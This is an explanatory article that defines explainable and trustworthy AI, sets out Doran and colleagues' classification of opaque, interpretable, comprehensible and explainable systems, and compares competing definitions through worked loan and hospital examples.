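# Explainable AI and trustworthy AI: what the terms mean and how they differ

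## What do explanation, transparency, reliance and trust mean?

Explainable AI is artificial intelligence whose workings or outputs a specified audience can understand. The audience might be the engineers who maintain a system, a doctor who reads its output, or a person whose loan application it scored. Trustworthy AI is AI that deserves people's trust. Whether it does depends on how well the system works and how whoever runs it behaves. Interest in both grew as courts, banks and hospitals adopted software that learns its rules from data, because often nobody, not even its builders, can follow how it gets from a case to a prediction.

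Writers often claim that explaining a system will lead people to trust it. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a dozen papers that make some version of this claim. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "explain" and "trust" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

### How a model can be accurate and still opaque

In older software, a programmer wrote the rules for predicting whether a borrower would default. In machine learning, a training procedure starts from thousands of past loans and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a formula until the formula's predictions fit what the borrowers did. Because the procedure adjusts the numbers only to improve this fit, no single number has to stand for something a loan officer would recognise, such as unsteady income. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current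 AI, may contain billions of these numbers, arranged in layers that each work on the results of the layer before.

To find out how accurate the model is, the bank tests it with loans it wasn't trained on and counts the mistakes. A model can pass this test even if nobody understands its formula.

An opaque system, or black box, is one whose user cannot see or follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two causes. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds technical illiteracy, where the workings may be open to inspection but the person inspecting them lacks the training to understand them. The kind of opacity matters because a court order could end secrecy but would do very little to make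 a network with a billion parameters comprehensible.

Accuracy on the test cases also doesn't show that the model learned the right thing. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's body. A clue like that can raise accuracy at one hospital but stop working when the equipment changes.

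### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means that information about a system is available, including how it works, the data behind it, its error rates and how an organisation uses it. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. One line of disclosure would fix the problem, but it would not explain any individual defendant's score.

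An explanation is an account, given to someone, of how or why a system produced an output. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) starts from the Oxford dictionary, which has no entry for "explainable" and gives two meanings for "explanation": an account that makes something clear, and a reason or justification for an action or belief. A justification doesn't always make clear how a decision was made. A bank clerk can justify refusing a loan by pointing to missed payments without knowing how the formula used them. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Upol Ehsan, who researches explanations for non-experts, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and insists on asking "explainable to whom?" For example, a credit model's source code may explain a great deal to its engineers and nothing to the applicant. Researchers have not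 agreed on one definition of "explainable" or "explanation".

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response to opacity is to avoid it from the start. An interpretable model is one whose path from input to output a person can study and follow directly. Against COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, Rudin sets a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

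- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Those rules are the whole model. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and object to them, for instance because the first rule counts being a young man against a defendant. It is hard to object in this way to a formula one has never seen.

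The list is short because CORELS charges for length. It searches for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

*share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each additional rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

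COMPAS is a slightly unusual black box, as Rudin points out, because only secrecy makes it opaque. Experts designed it without any standard machine learning method, and its documentation suggests it would count as interpretable if the company published the model.

The other response is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Often the method is a second, simpler model that imitates the first and produces statements such as "people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default". Other post-hoc explanations include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that the network used, and counterfactuals, such as "you would have got the loan if you had $1,000 less debt".

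The rule list is both the model and its explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can disagree with it. Rudin argues that it must disagree somewhere, because an explanation that imitated the model perfectly could replace it. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten. This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual about a single loan can be exactly right about that loan, but it leaves nearly everything else about the model undescribed.

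Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though it is the usual reason given for choosing an opaque model. In a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which exposed faults in the data that it then corrected. This evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of prior offences. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define. Chatbots work on raw text, which is closer to images than to tables.

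### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". Because the first party expects the other to do something that matters to them, they accept this vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control the other party.

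The definition distinguishes trust from predictability, risk-taking and cooperation. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, but they don't trust that boss with bad news. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but isn't vulnerable to another party. Two colleagues may cooperate without trusting each other because a manager would punish either of them for cheating. Trust also depends on what someone is being trusted to do, so a firm may trust an engineer with an analysis but not with its most important customer.

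Mayer and colleagues separate trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it. In their model, a person weighs their trust against the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk if the trust is greater. The same amount of trust can therefore lead to different behaviour. A doctor might follow a diagnostic program on a sprained ankle and overrule it on a tumour without changing their opinion of the program.

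Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever the person's attitude to the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, likewise treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Operators may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they are short of time, or because switching it on is more trouble than it saves. Experiments can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a record of people's choices, but neither measure can safely replace the other.

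Lee and See also extend the definition of trust to machines. They define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Mayer and colleagues were defining trust in another party who seems to act with a will of its own, and philosophers dispute whether the word "trust" applies to machines.

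Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that make trust in it deserved. In a person, Mayer and colleagues look for ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person trusting them) and integrity (keeping to principles that that person finds acceptable). Lee and See adapt these for automation as performance (how reliably the system does its job), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). People's trust depends on how they perceive these qualities, and their perceptions can be wrong. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a judge who puts great trust in a system for assessing defendants, although the system is racist.

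Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the other two, as examples from car navigation show. Kästner and colleagues imagine an elderly driver who knows that the navigation system is reliable but doesn't trust it because they are suspicious of new technology. If this driver also uses a paper map instead, the system is trustworthy, but the driver neither trusts it nor relies on it. Now suppose the maps in a hire car's system are ten years out of date. A visitor who has noticed this, but has no other way to find the hotel, follows the directions while expecting wrong turns. The visitor relies on an untrustworthy system without trusting it. The car's previous driver, who never noticed the old maps, trusted the system but didn't rely on it, because they knew the way and left it switched off.

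### Calibration, misuse and disuse

If people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, then more trust is not always better. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

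The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who studied automation in settings such as aviation. They use misuse to mean overreliance, where people stop monitoring a machine properly or let it bias their decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. For example, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

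Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one shift in a thousand, and the alarm always catches it but also goes off by mistake on 1% of the other shifts. Over a thousand shifts the crew will hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false. The crew will reasonably learn to ignore the alarm, even though its error rate is low. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse," in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who work alongside the machine. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so neither is purely the user's fault.

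Lee and See add that trust should rise and fall with a system's capability, which they call resolution, and should attach to the right part of the system at the right time, which they call specificity. For example, a driver whose navigation system is excellent on motorways and poor on farm tracks should trust it more on motorways. A middling level of trust everywhere might be well calibrated on average, but the driver would then rely on the system too much on farm tracks (misuse) and too little on motorways (disuse).

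These terms come from research on autopilots and factory controls, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, as in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. They also make the claim that explanation produces trust more precise. An explanation that raises trust in a poor system worsens calibration, which is how well people's trust matches the system's reliability.

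### What kind of work the three main publications are

Three very different kinds of publication are repeatedly cited to support statements about explainable and trustworthy AI. One is a short position paper by Doran and colleagues that proposes a set of categories. Its only data are a count of words such as "explain" and "interpret" in the proceedings of AI and cognitive science conferences from 2007 to 2016. Because the count only measures how often researchers use these words, it can't show that the proposed categories are the right ones.

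Ehsan and Riedl (2019) designed explanations and tested them on people. Georgia Tech (2019) announced Ehsan's contribution to a workshop that year as a position paper on how to design and evaluate explainable systems, but the full account of the experiments is in *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), which Riedl co-wrote. The team built a system that produces a plain-English reason for each move of a program playing the arcade game *Frogger*, and ran two user studies on how people perceived those reasons.

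Only *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Glikson and Woolley, 2020) is a literature review. It covers about twenty years of experiments and field studies, from several disciplines, on what leads people to trust AI. It examines trust as people feel and show it, not whether the systems deserved it.

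## How do Doran and colleagues classify explainable systems?

Doran and colleagues sort AI systems into opaque, interpretable and comprehensible ones, and add a fourth kind, the "truly explainable" system, as a goal for research. They were responding to the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton's complaint that papers used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on what it meant. The paper comes from a November 2017 workshop in Bari, but the proceedings, CEUR-WS's *Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and ML 2017* (2018), came out the following March, so some later authors date it to 2018.

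### The word count

Doran and colleagues counted words to find out how different fields talk about explanation. They searched the 2007 to 2016 proceedings of NIPS (machine learning, especially neural networks), ACL (language processing), ICCV and ECCV (computer vision) and COGSCI (cognitive science) for the strings "explain" or "explanation", "interpret", and "compreh". They normalised the counts to make years and conferences comparable, then drew word clouds from the words that appeared unusually often within a 20-word window around a match. In the abstract they refer to "paper titles", but in the body they describe a search through papers. The description in the body is almost certainly right, since few titles are long enough to need a 20-word window.

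Cognitive scientists used "explain" much more than the other three groups. At NIPS, use of the word had a small peak in 2008 and rose slightly in 2016. The paper plots only this word because the other two strings showed a similar pattern. In the word clouds, "explain" appeared with "participant", "task" and "effect" among cognitive scientists, with "features", "examples" and "words" at ACL, and with methods, algorithms and results at NIPS. Computer vision fell somewhere between ACL and NIPS. Doran and colleagues inferred that researchers sometimes want to know how a system's mechanism works, and sometimes how a particular input led to its output. Their interpretable and comprehensible systems correspond to these two interests.

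The string search is weak evidence for this. "Compreh" also matches "comprehensive", and "explain" matches a remark that a small dataset explains a poor result. Doran and colleagues suggest that COGSCI may rank highest just because cognitive science aims to explain the mind. They report neither corpus sizes nor a statistical test. The classification should therefore be judged by whether it sorts systems usefully.

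### The four notions

Doran and colleagues use "opaque" in its usual sense and compare an opaque system to an oracle. Their examples correspond to Rudin's two causes, secrecy and complexity. Closed-source software is opaque because its code is secret, while "genuine" black boxes are so complex that even reading the code gives no insight into the system's reasoning.

Interpretable systems are models that a user can study and follow, like the CORELS rule list, though following one may take some technical understanding. Doran and colleagues' examples include decision trees, regression models (which add up weighted inputs), and support vector machines (which draw a boundary between two classes of data). They think most users probably can't interpret a deep neural network, because it may learn its own features and transform them in complicated ways.

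A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output. The user relates these symbols, which are usually words but can be pictures, to the input and the output. In the paper's example, the system labels a photograph as a factory and lists objects in it. Users who know what factories contain will see why the objects fit the label. Comprehensibility is therefore a matter of degree, depending on how hard the user has to work to connect the symbols. It also varies between people, because some accept almost any connection between the objects and others want a much tighter one.

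Interpretability and comprehensibility are independent, because the first concerns access to a system's mechanism and the second concerns what the system outputs with its answer. A published formula that prints only a number is interpretable but not comprehensible in this sense. If the formula is secret but prints three helpful words with the number, it is comprehensible without being interpretable. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, call this second kind of system a "communicating black box" (Besold also co-wrote the original classification). The categories therefore overlap, since a comprehensible system can be opaque or interpretable.

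Doran and colleagues say a truly explainable system would itself formulate "a line of reasoning" about its decision, in terms of features that people understand, without needing a human to complete the explanation. In one design they sketch, a comprehensible system passes its symbols to a reasoning engine, a program that draws logical conclusions. The engine combines the symbols with a knowledge base of facts about how the concepts are related.

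### One refused loan, four ways

Suppose a bank buys a scoring model that uses two facts about an applicant: income, in tens of thousands of dollars a year, and the number of payments missed in the past year. The model computes

*z = −1 + 0.8 × income − 1.5 × missed payments*

and turns z into an approval probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). The bank approves the loan if the probability is at least 50%, which happens when z is zero or more. An applicant who earns $20,000 and has missed one payment gets z = −1 + 1.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. The probability is about 29%, so the bank refuses.

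If the seller keeps the formula secret, the system is opaque, and the applicant learns only that the answer is no. Besold and Uckelman write about nearly the same case that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for the refusal, but it explains no more than a parent's "because I said so" does to a child who wants more candy.

If the seller publishes the formula, the system becomes interpretable, and the applicant can try out changes. With no missed payments, z would be 0.6 and the probability about 65%, enough for approval. One missed payment offsets $18,750 of income (1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875), so with the missed payment on record, the applicant would have to earn $31,250. Reading the formula takes some skill. Doran and colleagues suggest comparing a regression's weights, but weights depend on units. If the bank measured income in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars, the weight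 on income would be 0.00008 instead of 0.8, and every decision would stay the same.

If the seller hides the formula again but prints two phrases with each refusal, here "missed payment" and "low income", the system becomes comprehensible. The applicant can guess that both counted, but can't tell that a year of paying on time would be enough. After reading the same two phrases, one applicant might start paying on time and another might look for a better job.

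For the fourth form, the bank adds a knowledge base with three rules:

- Anyone who has missed a payment in the past year has trouble repaying.
- Anyone who has trouble repaying and earns less than $30,000 is likely to default.
- The bank refuses anyone who is likely to default.

The reasoning engine starts from the missed payment and uses the first rule to conclude that the applicant has trouble repaying. It combines this with the income of $20,000 and uses the second rule to conclude that a default is likely. The third rule then leads to the refusal. The engine can turn these steps into a sentence: "We refused your loan because you missed a payment last year and earn less than $30,000, which makes a default likely." The knowledge base supplies the reason a missed payment matters, which the formula lacks. This is important to Doran and colleagues because they think rules learned from data,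 such as those in a decision tree, show how a system decides but not why.

### What the first three kinds leave to the user

In the first three forms, the applicant or the loan officer has to do the explaining. Doran and colleagues say that interpretable and comprehensible models "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". They call it dangerous to leave the explaining to human analysts, because people with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a later guide to the field that Derek Doran co-wrote, makes a similar point about saliency maps. Practitioners can read the same map differently, especially when they don't know which method produced it.

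The paper also compares AI systems to a doctor. Most patients treat a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. The doctor tells them about a few high-level signs in the results, much as a comprehensible system would. The same doctor can take colleagues through the technical steps from symptoms and tests to the diagnosis, and they can check those steps as an analyst checks an interpretable model. The preferable kind of system therefore depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. Doran and colleagues add that an explanation need not be complete. A doctor may simplify, build on a patient's partly mistaken ideas, or leave out worrying details that make no difference to the treatment.

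The comparison describes the audience for an explanation well, but it is less accurate about how a decision is reached. When a doctor explains a diagnosis to colleagues, they check the argument against the evidence and their knowledge of medicine. They don't see how the doctor reached the diagnosis, and the doctor may have recognised the disease at a glance and worked out the argument afterwards. An interpretable model shows its users the actual calculation that produced its output, which no doctor can do for a diagnosis.

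Researchers often expect explainable systems also to be safe and fair and to inspire trust. Doran and colleagues hold that these traits depend on the user as well as the machine. A person's bias for or against AI and past experience with it affect their trust, and judging fairness takes some understanding of a society's standards. They think it fortunate that current systems leave such judgements to people, who can stop an unethical recommendation before anyone acts on it. This view is somewhat in tension with their worry about leaving explanations to people, since an engine that picks the reasons will also influence the judgement.

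Doran and colleagues are right about trust, which is an attitude. But a lending model can refuse women more often than men with identical records even if the loan officer doesn't notice.

### Problems with the scheme

Regression is the paper's first example of an interpretable model, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that we could not understand the decisions of even a linear model if it had millions of features. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) sets a stricter standard called simulatability, which requires that the intended reader be able to work through the model's entire decision process in their head. This is generally possible only when there are few features and the underlying relationship is simple.

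Seeing a model's workings can make laypeople worse at predicting what it will do, even when it has only eight features. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for the prices of New York apartments. The model had either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Both models made the same predictions for the test apartments, so only the presentation differed. People who saw two features with their weights guessed best. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. The researchers suspect information overload. Yet by Doran and colleagues' definition, the eight-feature model with visible weights is clearly interpretable, at least for someone with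 the training.

Readability also depends on the reader when the reader is a machine. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed form of various statistical models and asked it questions, such as what a statistical model would predict for a given input. With ordinary linear regression, the language model passed 69% of the tests. It sometimes failed even when the printout held all the necessary information, for instance when it had to work backwards from a desired prediction to the input that would produce it. The language model was GPT-4o, which was old by 2026, and a newer one might well do better. But the researchers also had coding agents design new kinds of statistical model for GPT-4o to read, and it passed 80% of the tests with one that also predicted more accurately than linear regression, so readability depends on how a model is presented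 as well as on whether its formula is open.

Deep networks may be less opaque than Doran and colleagues assumed. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) adopts their senses of "interpretable" and "comprehensible" and argues that researchers can analyze a network as biologists analyze an organism, by finding the components that matter and working out what each one does. Rabiza cites an OpenAI study of a group of neurons that detects curves in images. The researchers set out to describe the group's algorithm in terms people could follow, and then to rebuild it from scratch in a new network. Such a description makes one small part of a network interpretable, in Doran and colleagues' sense, to experts.

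Comprehensible systems have a different weakness, in that their symbols may not mean what they appear to mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a driving system in which a neural network recognises objects and a set of correct rules chooses the action. The rules require the car to stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network systematically confuses the two, the car will still stop every time it should, so the system's accuracy is perfect, and training on every possible combination of lights and pedestrians would not correct the confusion. But if the system prints "red light" as its reason for stopping, the driver will be misled. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives a case where this is dangerous. An emergency vehicle may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians, and a system that confuses the two can't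 be relied on to follow both rules.

The driving system already has correct rules and reasons logically from its symbols, so the same problem affects truly explainable systems. A reasoning engine can also justify a decision that was made in some other way. In the loan example, an applicant who earns $10,000 and has missed no payments gets z = −0.2, and the bank refuses the loan. None of the three rules explains that refusal, so it is at least clear that a reason is missing. But if the seller replaces the formula with a network that decides by the applicant's postcode, while a separate program still prints "missed payment" and "low income", the engine will produce the same sentence for the first applicant as before. Each step in that sentence will be logically valid, but it will be a false account of how the decision was made.

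Something like this happened in an early attempt to build such an engine, described in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017). The team, which included Doran, took three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, with lists of the objects in each. They didn't use a trained network, but assumed for the demonstration that one had assigned the outdoor and indoor labels, which came with the dataset. They linked the objects to a knowledge base of about 25,000 terms and had a program search for descriptions that fitted all the outdoor pictures and none of the indoor ones. It returned ten, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no floor", but nothing in the method shows which of them, if any, a network would have used.

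The team called these first steps and acknowledged how much depends on the knowledge base. In another test, the program had to rule out "industrial supply" as well as furniture, because the knowledge base does not count a shelf as furniture. Some of the same researchers later applied the method to a real network in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024). They trained an image classifier and sorted photographs by whether they activated a given neuron. They then searched a hierarchy of about two million concepts for a label that separated the two groups, and checked how strongly the neuron responded to that concept. This gives evidence about what individual neurons detect, but a list of labelled neurons does not yet provide a line of reasoning about a decision.

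### Later uses and revisions

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, drop the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems as unnecessary in practice. They argue that a lack of access to a model's workings limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model, so a measure of the explanation's accuracy already covers the distinction. They call a system explainable if people can understand the model directly, or if it comes with an explanation that is understandable and faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the model. They require a faithful explanation to contain enough information to compute the output. The phrases "missed payment" and "low income" don't contain enough, so the comprehensible version of the loan system would fail their test.

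Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, also use the word "comprehensible", but as the name of the whole field. They divide the field into interpretable machine learning and explainable AI, with the latter covering only post-hoc explanations. They exclude methods that rationalise a decision by outside reasoning, independently of how the model made it. A reasoning engine like the one in the loan example could therefore fall outside their field, although Doran and colleagues considered it the only kind of system that truly explains.

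In later work, Doran, Ras and colleagues treat explanation more loosely. They decline to define it philosophically and count any information as an explanation if it helps a user understand a model's decisions and communicate them to others. On this view, the symbols from a comprehensible system are explanations if they help in this way, even without a reasoning engine.

Besold later questioned an assumption behind the fourth notion. Besold and Uckelman argue that a reason becomes an explanation only in a context, when it is relevant to what the person wanted to know and lets them act in a more informed way. The reason should be roughly true, but it need not be strictly true. They conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, and that no single answer from a machine is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone. If they are right, a system can't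 complete an explanation without its user, however good its reasoning engine is.

They also return to a test that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988, which the original paper mentions only in passing. Michie called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the system teaches its users what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. To test the loan model this way, researchers would give one group of loan officers the system's explanations and another group only the records of past loans, then compare how well the two groups judge new applicants.

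## Why is there no agreed definition of explainable AI?

Michie's test measures what users learn from a system. Many definitions of explainability leave out the user, which is one reason researchers can't agree on one. Some researchers use the word for a feature of the model, some for what a system tells people about its outputs, and some for what a person understands afterwards. A system can have one of these without the others, so it may be explainable under one definition but not another.

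### Lipton's kinds of interpretability

Doran and colleagues developed their classification in response to Lipton (2016), who complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers had no agreed definition of interpretability. Lipton considered whether they shared a definition that nobody had written down, but concluded from reading their papers that they didn't.

Lipton thinks people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test cases leaves out something they care about. For example, one pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This fitted the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have given them less care.

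What papers call interpretability falls into two groups, transparency and post-hoc interpretability. By transparency Lipton means understanding how a model works, rather than the availability of information about it. It has three levels:

- Simulatability, the strict standard described earlier, concerns the whole model, which a person must be able to work through in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
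- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on data they haven't seen. They have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Post-hoc interpretability covers whatever else people can learn from a trained model, for instance through a written explanation, a saliency map or a list of similar past cases. Lipton points out that humans, such as the doctor in Doran and colleagues' comparison, are interpretable only in this sense.

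Lipton uses these distinctions to reject the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but one with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model also often needs heavily engineered inputs that mean little on their own, which makes it less decomposable. Even a meaningful input can have a misleading weight. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

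Later papers kept Lipton's three terms but changed the meaning of the third, algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to how a model produces an output. Its example is a classifier that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but also requires an open mathematical process from input to output. A deep network does not meet Lipton's definition, because nobody can guarantee how its training will turn out, but it might meet the 2026 definition if its owner published all its parameters.

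### Definitions that include the user

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) report that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems easier to understand through effective explanations, and was interested in the psychology of explanation. They define an explainable AI system as one that can give a human user the reasons for its outputs, show where it performs well and badly, and help the user predict what it will do.

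The users Gunning and Aha have in mind include intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and operators who send out autonomous vehicles. They hold that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works. The programme therefore planned to compare people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and to measure their satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance and trust.

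DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, says the programme should enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" makes calibrated trust the aim, but it is easily dropped. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues written as the programme ended, gives the goal in its abstract as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems. That reads more like a plan to increase trust.

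Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) survey about 400 works in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They treat DARPA's goal as a definition and find it incomplete because it leaves out other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking that a system is fair. Their own definition starts from the Cambridge Dictionary, where an explanation makes something clear or easy to understand. Because what is clear depends entirely on the audience, they call an AI explainable, for a given audience, if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand.

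This definition improves on the word "explainable" alone, but it doesn't require the reasons to be true. It should, because a false account can seem perfectly clear. The survey's own glossary does include this condition, describing an explanation as a stand-in for the system that is both accurate and comprehensible.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on research into how people explain things to each other. This research suggests that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected. Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable AI*, see this as an opportunity for designers, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases and can leave out most of the causes. Explanations are also social, because people fit them to what they think the other person already believes.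 If this is right, explainability can't be a property of a model alone, because the same facts may answer one person's question but not another's.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, go further and define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". They summarise their view in a formula:

*explainability = reasoning (transparency | background knowledge)*

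The vertical bar means "given". Either the explainer or the recipient reasons from what the system reveals, in light of what the recipient already knows. Nobody can put numbers into this formula, but it shows where an explanation can fail. A person might lack the knowledge to interpret what the system reveals, or have the knowledge but face too much material to reason about. Sokol and Flach would test understanding by asking questions, as schools do. They don't consider simulatability enough, because people can carry out a calculation by rote without understanding it. The drawback of their definition is that nobody can certify a system as explainable before trying it on the people it is for.

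### One hospital system, several verdicts

Suppose a hospital uses a decision tree to choose which discharged patients get a home visit from a nurse. Each patient's path through the tree consists of twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether they live alone, and each answer determines the next question. The whole tree therefore contains 4,095 questions and has 2^12 = 4,096 possible endings. The hospital publishes the whole tree but tells patients only the decision.

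The tree is decomposable because every question has a plain meaning. Lipton notes that whether a decision tree is simulatable depends on what has to be simulated. A person can follow one patient's path through this tree in a minute, but can't keep all 4,095 questions in mind at once.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would probably call the tree interpretable but not explainable to patients, since it gives them no details or reasons. Sokol and Flach say that a small tree can be both transparent and explainable to someone who knows how to read it, but that a large one loses its explanatory power because most readers can't reason about so much structure. Their remedy is a program that finds a neighbouring ending with the opposite decision and reports the difference. Here it might print "You would have got a visit if you lived alone", which also answers the contrastive question that Miller expects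 patients to ask.

Now suppose the hospital replaces the tree with a secret neural network. It prints the same kind of sentence, after checking it by rerunning the network with that one answer changed. The patient can no longer see any part of the model, yet some of the verdicts improve.

| Definition | Published tree that prints only the decision | Secret network that prints the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
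| Decomposability (Lipton) | Yes | No |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | For one path, but not for the whole tree | No |
| Explainable to patients (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | No | Yes, if they find it clear |
| Explainable to patients (Sokol and Flach) | Not to most of them | Yes, if they understand the decision |
| Explainable (Gunning and Aha) | No | No |

Both versions fail DARPA's definition because neither gives users any idea of where the system does badly.

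### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Ordinary English doesn't clearly distinguish "explain" from "interpret". Sokol and Flach point out that Merriam-Webster defines "interpret" as to explain the meaning of something. They list 17 terms that researchers use for roughly the same idea, including "intelligibility", "explicability" and "sensemaking". They also find many circular definitions, such as one in which something is explainable when we can interpret it.

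Authors who care only that somebody can understand the system tend to treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Miller, for example, follows Biran and Cotton in defining both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

Others use "interpretable" and "explainable" as opposites, because they care where the understanding comes from. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and objects to "explaining" black boxes with a second model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly treat interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one, which covers anything the model does to clarify its workings.

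A third group treats either interpretability or explainability as part of the other, but disagrees about which is broader. Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as one part of interpretability. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that the people it interviewed, who work on language software, saw explainability as the broader term. In 10 of the 15 interviews, they tied interpretability to the inner workings of a model.

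These conventions can change what a recommendation means. If Rudin says hospitals should use interpretable models, she is ruling out black boxes. In Lipton's vocabulary, the same sentence might allow a black box with a saliency map.

### Transparency without explanation

The published tree explains nothing to a patient, even though it is transparent. The sentence about living alone does explain a decision, but it reveals almost nothing about the network. Even a short tree can mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training looked at a diagram of a decision tree and wrongly assumed that the first question was the most important.

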